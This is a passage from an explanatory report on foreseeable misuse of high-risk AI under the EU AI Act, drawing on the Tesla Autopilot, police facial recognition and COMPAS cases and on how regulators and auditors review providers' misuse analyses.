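Deployers have reason to distrust a manual with fifty prohibitions. Article 26 of the Act requires them to take measures to use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions, so each prohibition the provider adds can become a duty for a school using the system. The provider avoids paying for a design change, while the school has to supervise its teachers more closely. Makers of general-purpose tools have another motive for adding prohibitions, since clear exclusions can spare them duties under the Act.

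Still, a school can't avoid a misuse that nobody has told it about, and software can't enforce every limit. The exam tool, for example, can't detect when a head teacher is using printed marks to decide promotions. A clear prohibition is useful in such cases, even if it makes the list longer.

Whether a prohibition shifts blame depends largely on what else the provider did. Article 9 prioritises design changes over information, so a ban on repeated uploads is a poor substitute for a tool that can recognise a script. This is easy to check in the risk management file. If 40 of the 50 forbidden uses have no control except the prohibition, the provider should be able to explain why it couldn't reduce each of those 40 risks through design or a safeguard.

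## How do forecasts compare with the misuse that later occurs?

Nobody can yet check a misuse forecast made under the AI Act against events, because no provider has had to make one. The best substitutes are three American products with long public records: Tesla's Autopilot, police facial recognition software, and COMPAS, a score used to predict whether an offender will reoffend. These records show what people foresaw, what they did about it and what users then did. It is much harder to tell from them whether anyone predicted how often the misuse would happen, since none of the makers seems to have published such an estimate.

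### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Drivers had to supervise it constantly, and Tesla evidently expected that some might not. When chief executive Elon Musk introduced the software in October 2015, he cautioned that drivers still had to pay attention (AP, 2023).

Besides warning drivers, Tesla had the car check for hands on the steering wheel, and a driver who ignored its alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted both measures when it closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend.

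The agency opened another investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. As NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains, investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

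| What happened | Crashes | The driver's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | Reacted late or not at all, although an attentive driver had time to |
| It left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | Used Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations |
| It left the road after Autosteer switched off | 111 | Moved the wheel, and apparently didn't notice that this had cancelled Autosteer |

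The frontal collisions did the most harm, killing 14 people and injuring 49.

To judge whether drivers had been paying attention, the investigators estimated how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. They had enough data for 109 of the frontal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten seconds or more in 19. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

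Yet the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. The monitoring had worked as designed, but a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention. Better sensors may not fully solve this. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away".

Other design choices made inattention more likely. If a driver corrected the steering by hand, Autosteer switched off, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed on their own. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that competitors generally used words such as "assist". It concluded that the mismatch between weak monitoring and a very capable system "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It found that such misuse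 had played "an apparent role" in at least 13 fatal crashes.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, which in practice meant sending them new software. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the company conceded that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but added that it did not concur with the agency's analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

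| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer is off | An optional setting that also switches off cruise control, so that the car slows down noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
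| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two of the models |

Only the optional setting changes what the car does after an honest mistake. It was off by default in cars that were already in use when they received the update, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla also left Autosteer available on ordinary roads, although it had designed the basic version for controlled-access highways.

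NHTSA soon doubted that the changes were enough. In April 2024, it opened a new inquiry after learning of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The crashes included all three types. In a preliminary test with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

A remedy that prevented most crashes would still leave some, so twenty crashes don't prove that this one failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of crashes each change would prevent, and how Tesla had tested the changes on people. According to Michigan Public (2024), the agency also asked Tesla to list every job involved in evaluating human behaviour, give the qualifications of the people who did those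 jobs, and say whether the jobs still existed. An authority could reasonably ask the same questions of any provider that claims to have controlled a misuse.

By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not seem to have decided yet whether the update works. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an unofficial and undated list, shows the inquiry as open, and the agency does not appear to have published a closing report. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in the United States and Canada in January 2026, after a dispute with California's vehicle regulator over misleading marketing (Electrek, 2026).

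Tesla now sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also needs a driver ready to take over. NHTSA is investigating whether that system fails to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and could lead to another recall, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

### Facial recognition

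Police facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of similar faces. The list can therefore be full of plausible candidates even when the right person isn't in the database.

The early evidence of misuse comes mainly from *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school. In one case, New York detectives ran a blurred image of a man suspected of stealing beer through facial recognition software and got no useful matches. One of them thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they submitted a photo of Harrelson instead, picked a candidate from the results and arrested him. Garvie also found that the department edited photos before searching, for example by pasting a closed mouth from another person's picture over an open one. Some other police departments allowed searches with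 an artist's sketch.

Probably no vendor had predicted the Harrelson search. At least one did anticipate the use of sketches, because it advertised a tool for turning them into searchable images. Under the AI Act, that advertisement would make sketches part of the system's intended purpose, so the company would have to show that the system works on them.

The more serious misuse is treating a match as proof. Police forces foresaw this and warned against it in writing. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. The document with the match had carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, and a note that the match was only a lead and not sufficient grounds for an arrest. A detective had then shown a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor had picked Williams.

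Five years later, warnings like this were still not preventing misuse. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on records from 23 police departments. Fifteen had arrested people picked out by the software, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests, but most departments keep few public records of their searches, so nobody knows the real number.

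In August 2025 The New York Times described another case, in which a witness had picked a man from a set of photos after a facial recognition search. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the person the witness had first described. Asking a witness is a weak human check on such a search because the software has already searched a large database for someone who looks like the culprit, and an honest witness may well choose that person too.

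Detroit changed its procedure in 2024 when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. This prohibits the steps known to have led from a match to a wrongful arrest, which the sentence in capital letters had still allowed.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that identify people remotely. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate. Two officers comparing the same two photos could still make the same mistake, so a provider should not treat this rule as a complete control.

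### COMPAS

Northpointe, an American company, built COMPAS to help prison and probation services manage offenders, for example in deciding who needs treatment or close supervision. Judges began to see its scores in the reports they receive before sentencing.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower in Wisconsin. The prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a year in a county jail, but the judge rejected the agreement after seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, a co-founder of the company behind COMPAS, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence from the start without COMPAS.

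Brennan, the developer, told ProPublica that he had at first wanted to stay away from the courts but gradually came to accept that use. The design stayed much the same. Under the AI Act, the provider would have had to either treat sentencing as a foreseeable misuse or add it to the intended purpose, and analyse the risks in both cases.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing his high scores among other reasons. Loomis's COMPAS report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. It ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how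 long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves.

The court then required a written notice in every such report that includes a COMPAS score. Judges must learn from it that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors
- the scores describe groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person as high-risk
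- some studies suggest that the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- its makers developed it for decisions by the prison service, not for sentencing

These are good cautions, but a judge who reads that a score from 1 to 10 may be biased still doesn't know whether a 9 should be an 8 or a 5. The *Harvard Law Review* made a related criticism in 2017 and doubted that the notice would make judges more sceptical in practice.

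### Where the forecasts went wrong

In all three cases, somebody had predicted the central misuse in writing or in public: that drivers would stop watching the road, that police would treat a lead as proof, and that a score might influence the length of a sentence. The larger failure was expecting a warning, or an easily satisfied monitoring system, to prevent the misuse.

The forecasts were less accurate in their details. Tesla expected inattention, but in 111 of the 467 crashes, or about 24%, drivers had apparently switched off Autosteer without realising it. That is closer to a use error than to carelessness, and a warning to pay attention is poorly suited to preventing it. Police forces expected officers to be overconfident in a match, but that forecast does not cover a detective who uploads an actor's face. An entry such as "user relies too much on the system" may therefore be correct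 but too vague to help anyone design a control.

Three famous cases are also a biased sample. They became scandals partly because ignored warnings are newsworthy and leave documents behind. If a provider never thought of a misuse, there may be no record of the failure, and if a design change prevents a misuse, journalists won't write about it. The cases are good evidence that foresight isn't enough to prevent misuse, but they can't show how often providers fail to foresee it.

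### How well warnings work

*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, a 1997 meta-analysis by Cox and colleagues, found that on average warnings do make people behave more safely. The effect depends heavily on how much effort it takes to comply. In experiments by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues in the 1980s, people were much more likely to put on protective equipment when it lay beside them than when they had to fetch it. Reading ninety exam scripts takes a teacher an evening, so a warning to read them all is likely to have little effect.

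Repetition also weakens warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of on-screen drug safety alerts. Ignoring them was often reasonable because many were irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who has dismissed many useless alerts may also dismiss a valid one.

Drivers similarly learn how to deal with alerts. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They learned the sequence and responded sooner, so the warnings escalated less often. The institute was pleased that the alerts changed behaviour, but wanted better safeguards to ensure that drivers were more attentive. A provider that measures only how quickly users respond to an alert could easily mistake faster responses for greater attention.

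The hiring experiment with recruiters and bankers also showed that people can follow biased advice despite a warning. Changing the order of work seems more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people who made nutrition decisions with help from an AI system. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its answer, or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation, but still accepted some. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for companies that have to sell the product.

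Warnings may still be useful, but this evidence limits how much a provider can claim that one reduces misuse. The hiring company needed to reduce the share of employers using a cut-off by two thirds, from 30% to 10%. It would need its own test results before claiming that a sentence in the manual could do that.

### What incident counts leave out

Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, reported 233 AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. These counts cannot show whether AI became more dangerous, because people also used it far more and journalists were more interested in it.

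Two figures are missing: the number of uses, and the share of incidents that anyone reports. Suppose two exam tools each have 20 reported incidents (the figures are invented):

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 20 |
| Share of incidents reported | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 200 |
| Scripts marked | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 scripts | 4 | 400 |

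Tool B is a hundred times worse, but the two look identical in a database.

Even for medical devices, where reporting is compulsory, the data contain little information about misuse. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) followed 950 AI devices authorised in the United States. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were wrong measurements or diagnoses, which are faults in the product. Babic and colleagues (2025) found only 943 reports of adverse events or malfunctions for 823 AI devices over more than a decade, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Problems with the other devices probably went unreported.

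Neither study measured how often clinicians used a device outside its stated purpose. A doctor who runs an adult X-ray tool on a child's image has little reason to report it if nothing goes wrong, and may not connect the tool with any harm that follows. Good figures on this "off-label" use of medical AI still seem to be lacking.

Automatic data collection gives an incomplete record of crashes. Tesla's cars send data over the mobile network, but only if there is a signal and the antenna survives the crash. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police report. The agency discovered Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's data. Most other carmakers in the inquiry relied on customers' complaints and knew even less about crashes, so comparing raw totals would have been unfair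 to Tesla. NHTSA instead looked at what happened in each crash, including how long the hazard had been visible.

The first account of an incident can also be wrong. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. Condon reported that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A database entry based on the first news reports would have recorded the wrong cause.

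### Feeding experience back into the analysis

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The plan for this post-market monitoring is part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how its system interacts with other AI systems. The results feed into the monitoring step of the Article 9 cycle.

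The Act doesn't explain how to compare the data with the original forecast. A provider could do it as follows:

1. Before release, choose a sign of each important misuse that will be visible in the data, and the level at which the estimate would be wrong enough to matter.
2. After release, replace the guesses in the risk management file with measured figures.
3. Recalculate the remaining risk, and compare it with the limit set beforehand.
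4. If a misuse is new, add it and find out why the earlier search missed it.
5. Change the control if the risk is too high, then measure again.

The exam company had guessed that 4 of its 2,000 teachers would upload a favourite pupil's script repeatedly, and its limit would not survive 20 such teachers. Suppose that it checks the records of 300 teachers and finds none who did. This is less reassuring than it sounds. When a sample of *n* people contains no cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level:

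3 / 300 = 1%, or 20 of 2,000 teachers

The company therefore can't rule out a breach of its own limit. Since the tool records every upload anyway, it should check all 2,000.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The harm may be indirect, and the definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so a provider can't decline to report an incident merely because its software worked as designed and a user misused it.

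The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

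Neither article will have practical effect until the high-risk rules start. The provider will then hear of a wrongful death within days, but a thousand slightly unfair marks may never be reported, so the company will depend on its own monitoring to detect most misuse of the exam tool.

### Why a provider may not see the misuse

Much of the relevant behaviour happens outside the software. The exam tool can record that a teacher accepted a mark after four seconds, but not that the head teacher printed the results and used them to decide promotions. If a school runs the tool on its own computers, the provider may not see even the tool's own records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but doesn't give the provider a general right to read them. Data protection law can also limit how closely a provider may track individual teachers.

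Deployers have to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. But their specific duty to report a risk and suspend use applies only when use "in accordance with the instructions" may create the risk. A school that ignores the instructions has no equally clear duty to report itself until a serious incident occurs. It also has a motive not to, and may not realise that it is doing anything wrong, like the employers who believed that their recruitment software only supported human decisions.

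The provider can close part of this gap by using its contracts to ask schools for monthly totals, such as the share of marks that teachers changed. These would help it spot schools where teachers may not be reading the scripts, without identifying anyone. If teachers change 5% of marks in most schools and none in one, the provider should contact that school. It could also interview a few schools each year and search exam appeals for complaints.

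Forecasts are hardest to compare with later misuse when the police use the system. Article 72 doesn't cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement deployers, and there are good reasons not to send details of a live investigation to a software company. A provider of facial recognition may therefore never learn which photos officers submitted or whom they arrested, unless the police agree to share that information once a case is closed.

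## How do regulators and auditors judge whether the analysis is adequate?

No one outside the provider has to read the exam tool's misuse analysis before the tool goes on sale. The provider checks its own work and signs a declaration that the tool complies with the law. An official may read the analysis later, perhaps after a complaint, and then have to decide whether the provider looked hard enough for misuse. The AI Act has no explicit test for that, but reviewers of medical devices have made similar judgements for years.

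### Who looks before the sale?

The Act calls the self-check "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes the procedure. The provider verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that it developed the system as the documentation describes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this is the route for every area in Annex III except biometrics.

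Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control, which means assessing their own compliance, only if they have fully applied the harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. If the risk management standard is still missing in December 2027, the provider of an emotion recognition system will therefore probably have to show its misuse analysis to a notified body. Once the standards are complete, a provider that fully applies them can choose internal control.

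| System | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Exam or hiring tool | The provider |
| Emotion recognition for private customers | The provider if it has fully applied the standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Face recognition for the police | The same, except that the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body |
| AI in a medical device | A notified body, where medical device law requires one |

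Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, high-risk status alone doesn't force a manufacturer of a regulated product to use a notified body if the product's own law offers a choice. A manufacturer that chooses not to use one must have applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a notified body does take part, it must now assess the provider's quality management system and audit it periodically, which the original text did not require for these products.

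Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies examine the technical documentation, can get full access to the training and test data where they need it, and may demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. They can ask for access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have failed. A notified body that doubted a manufacturer's claim about an X-ray tool for adults could therefore insist on a test with children's images.

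A provider that wants an early outside opinion can apply to a sandbox, which each member state must have running by August 2027. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), small companies normally take part free of charge, and the authority gives them a report at the end. Other authorities and notified bodies must take that report "positively into account", though it doesn't replace the conformity assessment. This looks like the cheapest way for the exam company to have an official read its misuse analysis before release.

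A provider that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox must also send its test plan to the authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved, so approval doesn't prove that the authority reviewed the plan.

### What can an authority do afterwards?

The supervising authority depends on the system. The regulator for medical devices will normally check AI in those devices, and financial supervisors will check AI that banks use in their financial services. Each member state chooses who supervises exam tools.

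Since the amendment, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, it supervises an exam marker that a chatbot company builds on its own model and sells, while a national authority supervises one from an exam company that rents the same model. A national authority that suspects the chatbot company of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

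Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give authorities full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. Authorities can get the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have either exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. This restriction matters little for most questions about misuse, because the code doesn't show how people use the system, such as whether teachers read the scripts.

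The EU's general law on market surveillance may be more useful here because it allows authorities to obtain products under a cover identity. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use that power remotely. For example, an inspector could open an account as a fictional teacher, upload the same script five times and see how the system responds.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can read the documents too. Since July 2026 they have had to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider if necessary.

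If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system meets all of the Act's requirements. A complaint about one misuse can therefore lead to a review of the system's compliance as a whole. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page, an authority that finds a breach must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The provider has at most 15 working days to do so, or less if the authority or the law covering that product sets a shorter period. By comparison, Uber took about six months to fix its software after the Tempe crash. The exam company could perhaps switch off the "accept all" button by the deadline, but a proper redesign would take longer, and it might have to withdraw the tool in the meantime.

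Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that presents a risk even though it complies with the Act. This seems right, since a competent team can miss a dangerous misuse.

Fines come on top. For large companies, the limit of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which the law firm CMS gives for most breaches, means whichever figure is higher, so the percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and since July 2026 for small mid-caps as well, the lower figure applies. If the exam company has a turnover of €4 million, the most it can pay is

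3% × €4 million = €120,000

That would pay for 15 rounds of watching teachers at €8,000 each. For a company of this size, withdrawal is probably the bigger threat.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the companies it supervises, for example until they hand over information it has ordered them to provide.

### How can a reviewer test the analysis?

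Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspector has three days to judge the exam company's misuse analysis, which has 60 entries. That isn't enough time to check them all properly, so the inspector picks ten at random and follows each one from its source through the estimate and the control to the signed test report. If 12 of the 60 have no real test behind them, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector has to choose the entries because the company would naturally offer its ten best.

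One of the ten might be the entry on repeated uploads, which is based on a test of whether version 2.4 of the tool recognised scripts it had already marked. The inspector first finds out which version schools are using now, then photographs 20 scripts again and uploads them. If the recorded failure rate of 2% still holds, three or more failures would happen less than 1% of the time, so three failures would be good evidence that something had changed.

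Tracing entries this way exposes weak ones, but it can't reveal misuses that the company never listed, so the inspector has to look for those elsewhere.

Reviewers can start with incident records for similar products. In an afternoon, a reviewer could have used such records to find the omitted doses that the London hospital teams left out of their analysis.

The inspector should also write down ten misuses of the exam tool before opening the company's list, because it is hard to think of anything new after reading sixty examples. If six of the ten are on the list, the company has found perhaps 60% of the misuses an outsider would think of, but with only ten scenarios, the true figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The four missing scenarios are therefore more useful than the percentage. The company may have rejected one for a good reason, or listed it under another name. But if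 one of the four is a teacher copying the marks unread, the analysis is inadequate, however many other misuses it includes.

Engineers are the best source on what the file leaves out. The inspector could choose five recent bug reports that involve something a user did, look for each one in the file, and ask the engineers who handled them what happened next. It would be better to question the engineers without their managers in the room. During an inspection, the AI Office can ask a company's staff for explanations and record their answers.

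The analysts' backgrounds also matter. If five engineers wrote the list of foreseeable misuses for a system used in schools, and none of them has worked in a school, the inspector knows to check for misuses that someone with that experience would have foreseen.

Last, the inspector should compare today's file with a copy from a year ago. If schools have complained since then and the entries haven't changed, the company has probably stopped doing the analysis. It is also a bad sign if all sixty entries date from the week before the launch.

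### Why not count the scenarios?

The number of listed misuses is simple to compare between companies, but companies can inflate it easily. The exam company could turn one misuse into four by making separate entries for teachers who copy marks because they are tired, hurried, ill or bored. It could also use a language model to generate a thousand more entries. A higher count might then mean that the important entries are harder to find.

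Counting listed misuses also penalises good design. When the exam company removes its "mark again" button, the misuses that depended on it disappear and the list gets shorter.

Still, a very low number can suggest that the analysis is incomplete. If the exam company lists only three misuses, an inspector can probably think of another quickly.

### How can a probability mislead a reviewer?

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show how widely risk estimates can vary as a result. The chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year can be very high, because it builds up across users and over time.

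For the exam tool, suppose that one script in 100,000 gets an unchecked wrong mark that costs the pupil a university place, and that schools run 200,000 scripts a year through the tool. The chance of at least one such case in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>200,000</sup> ≈ 86%

A company could correctly report either "0.001%" or "86%" in its file. A reviewer who sees only the first figure may accept the risk without examining it closely.

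Missing data can have the same effect. If a provider estimates probability only from what it has observed, it will assign a harm that nobody has recorded a probability of zero, and therefore a risk of zero. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out that this gives providers a reason to collect little data. They call such choices "risk hacking", meaning that a provider picks whichever interpretation suits it.

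They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, since they don't think any single one is right for every case. This would take the exam company almost no extra work, because it can calculate the yearly figure from the figure per script. A reviewer could also ask for a cautious estimate, at the top of the plausible range, alongside the central one.

Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor considers how bad a harm would be before assessing its probability. Multiplying the two could make an extreme but very unlikely harm look like a small risk, yet the Act bans some practices regardless of how probable the harm is. Their argument rests mainly on how the Act sorts systems into risk levels, so it is weaker support for a rule about reviewing a file under Article 9, but it seems sound as practical advice. An inspector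 with three days could pick five of the ten entries at random and the other five from those with the worst possible harm, including any that the company has dismissed as unlikely.

### What do medical reviewers ask?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar view of severity from experience. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, it tells manufacturers that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that severity is a better guide to whether the design needs to change. Manufacturers have to identify every task where a mistake could cause serious harm, called a critical task, and test those tasks with real users.

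For devices where use errors could do serious harm, FDA reviewers expect a report that covers the users and their surroundings, known problems with similar devices, the analysis of use-related hazards and the final test. Reviewers can compare the manufacturer's list of hazards with the known problems. Even if the overall success rate in the test is good, the manufacturer has to explain why each serious error happened, partly by asking the participants, and whether a design change could prevent it.

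The guidance counts uses that the manufacturer could have anticipated but didn't consider as a source of use-related hazards, which is close to the AI Act's idea of foreseeable misuse. But the FDA, like the medical device standard on use errors, treats "abnormal use" separately, so a reviewer who followed its approach might never ask about the teacher who favours a pupil.

German notified bodies for medical devices publish a joint questionnaire on AI through their association, IG-NB, and the European association Team-NB adopted a version in 2024. It focuses on the manufacturer's processes, including staff competence, data management and monitoring after release. It also covers how the device handles inputs outside its specification, which many misuses produce. For the exam tool, which was built for history essays, the equivalent question would be how it handles a physics script.

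MDCG 2025-6, the EU's official guidance on how medical device law and the AI Act fit together, came out in June 2025, a year before the amendment. Manufacturers can build the AI Act's risk management into their existing process, which will save work. But the guidance doesn't seem to give assessors a test for whether a manufacturer has searched hard enough for misuse.

### Has anyone tried out such reviews under the AI Act?

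The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues is one of the more detailed attempts to specify what an assessor should do. They broke eleven groups of the Act's duties into 48 smaller requirements and attached 66 checks to them. Nine of the checks are for risk management. Only one of those nine tests how the system behaves, and the other eight examine processes and documents.

None of the nine items on the list mentions misuse. The closest is "structured risk identification", which an assessor could tick for a company that had never thought about teachers copying marks. Elsewhere, the mapping includes red-teaming and stress tests with edge cases, which would catch some attempts to trick the system. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the list as exhaustive and expect others to extend it, so a reviewer could add a check for misuse.

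Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to software from the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. Some results describe completed work, such as tests with simulated attacks, while others are still instructions, such as to monitor for changes in the vehicle's network traffic. They don't report whether the software would pass an assessment. The exercise shows that someone can fill in the mapping for a real product, but it doesn't show whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

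The sandboxes could provide better evidence, because national authorities have to publish yearly reports on them, or at least summaries, including incidents and lessons learned. So far, no one seems to have published a sandbox report or pilot audit that includes a judgment of a provider's misuse analysis.

### Should providers assess themselves?

Critics have objected to self-assessment since the Commission proposed the Act. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in 2021 that most providers would never need a notified body, and that even providers of biometric systems would not need one once standards existed. Critics worry that a company will fill in the forms and sign the declaration without learning anything. This worry is serious for misuse because a provider that searches for it badly will believe it has little to report.

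A recent open letter makes a related complaint about the rules for the most capable AI models. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The letter isn't about exam tools, but providers of those tools also declare their own compliance.

Supporters of self-assessment first point to the cost of verification, which the Commission estimated in 2021 at €3,000 to €7,500 for the supplier of a high-risk system. That doesn't look ruinous, but it would hardly pay for a thorough review with new tests, and any delay also costs a start-up money.

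Their argument about expertise is stronger. Existing notified bodies have experience with products such as lifts and pacemakers, but probably few of their staff have watched a teacher mark a large batch of exam scripts. The Act's recitals cite certifiers' limited experience as a reason to restrict outside assessment, at least at first.

An outside assessor doesn't guarantee much either. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Providers also choose and pay their notified body, so it has a commercial reason not to be the strictest on the market.

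A notified body would probably catch a provider that had done almost no analysis, but would be less reliable at spotting a misuse that a careful provider had missed. Self-assessment can work for tools like the exam marker if companies believe they may be inspected later. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

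### Can the authorities do the job?

The nearest evidence comes from New York City. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary of it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

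The department relied mainly on complaints, and received two in two years. The city's helpline misrouted three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Applicants also rarely know that software has ranked them, so few would have had reason to call.

Employers in New York can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply.

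All of this concerns bias audits, and checking whether a summary is on a website is much easier than judging a misuse analysis. The EU's authorities will have wider powers and can impose far larger fines. But if they don't have the staff to look for violations themselves, they will also depend on complaints, and pupils are no more likely than job applicants to know what went wrong.

In late 2026, some member states are still setting up their supervisory authorities. They had to name them by 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere in the country to file complaints.

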